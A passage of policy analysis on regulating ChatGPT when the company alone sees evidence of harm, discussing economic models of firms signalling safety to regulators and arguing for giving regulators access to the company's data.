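The assumption that fits ChatGPT worst is that everyone sees the evidence. OpenAI may see a harm for months while the regulator still takes the lack of reported harm as a sign of safety. Ottaviani and Wickelgren consider a company that alone knows how harmful its product is. It may change its visible behaviour to convince the regulator that the product is safe, for instance by limiting how often users can forward messages. This can help society even if the regulator never sees the data, but in their main result it works only if safer products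 are also more profitable. If a chatbot earns more by making its users dependent, the company with the most harmful product gains the most from making it look safe.

Secrecy also affects who should investigate. Figueroa and colleagues take the regulator's cost of investigation as given, but for ChatGPT that cost depends largely on whether the law gives the regulator access to OpenAI's data. Such access would shift part of the investigation to the regulator without requiring OpenAI to volunteer evidence against itself.
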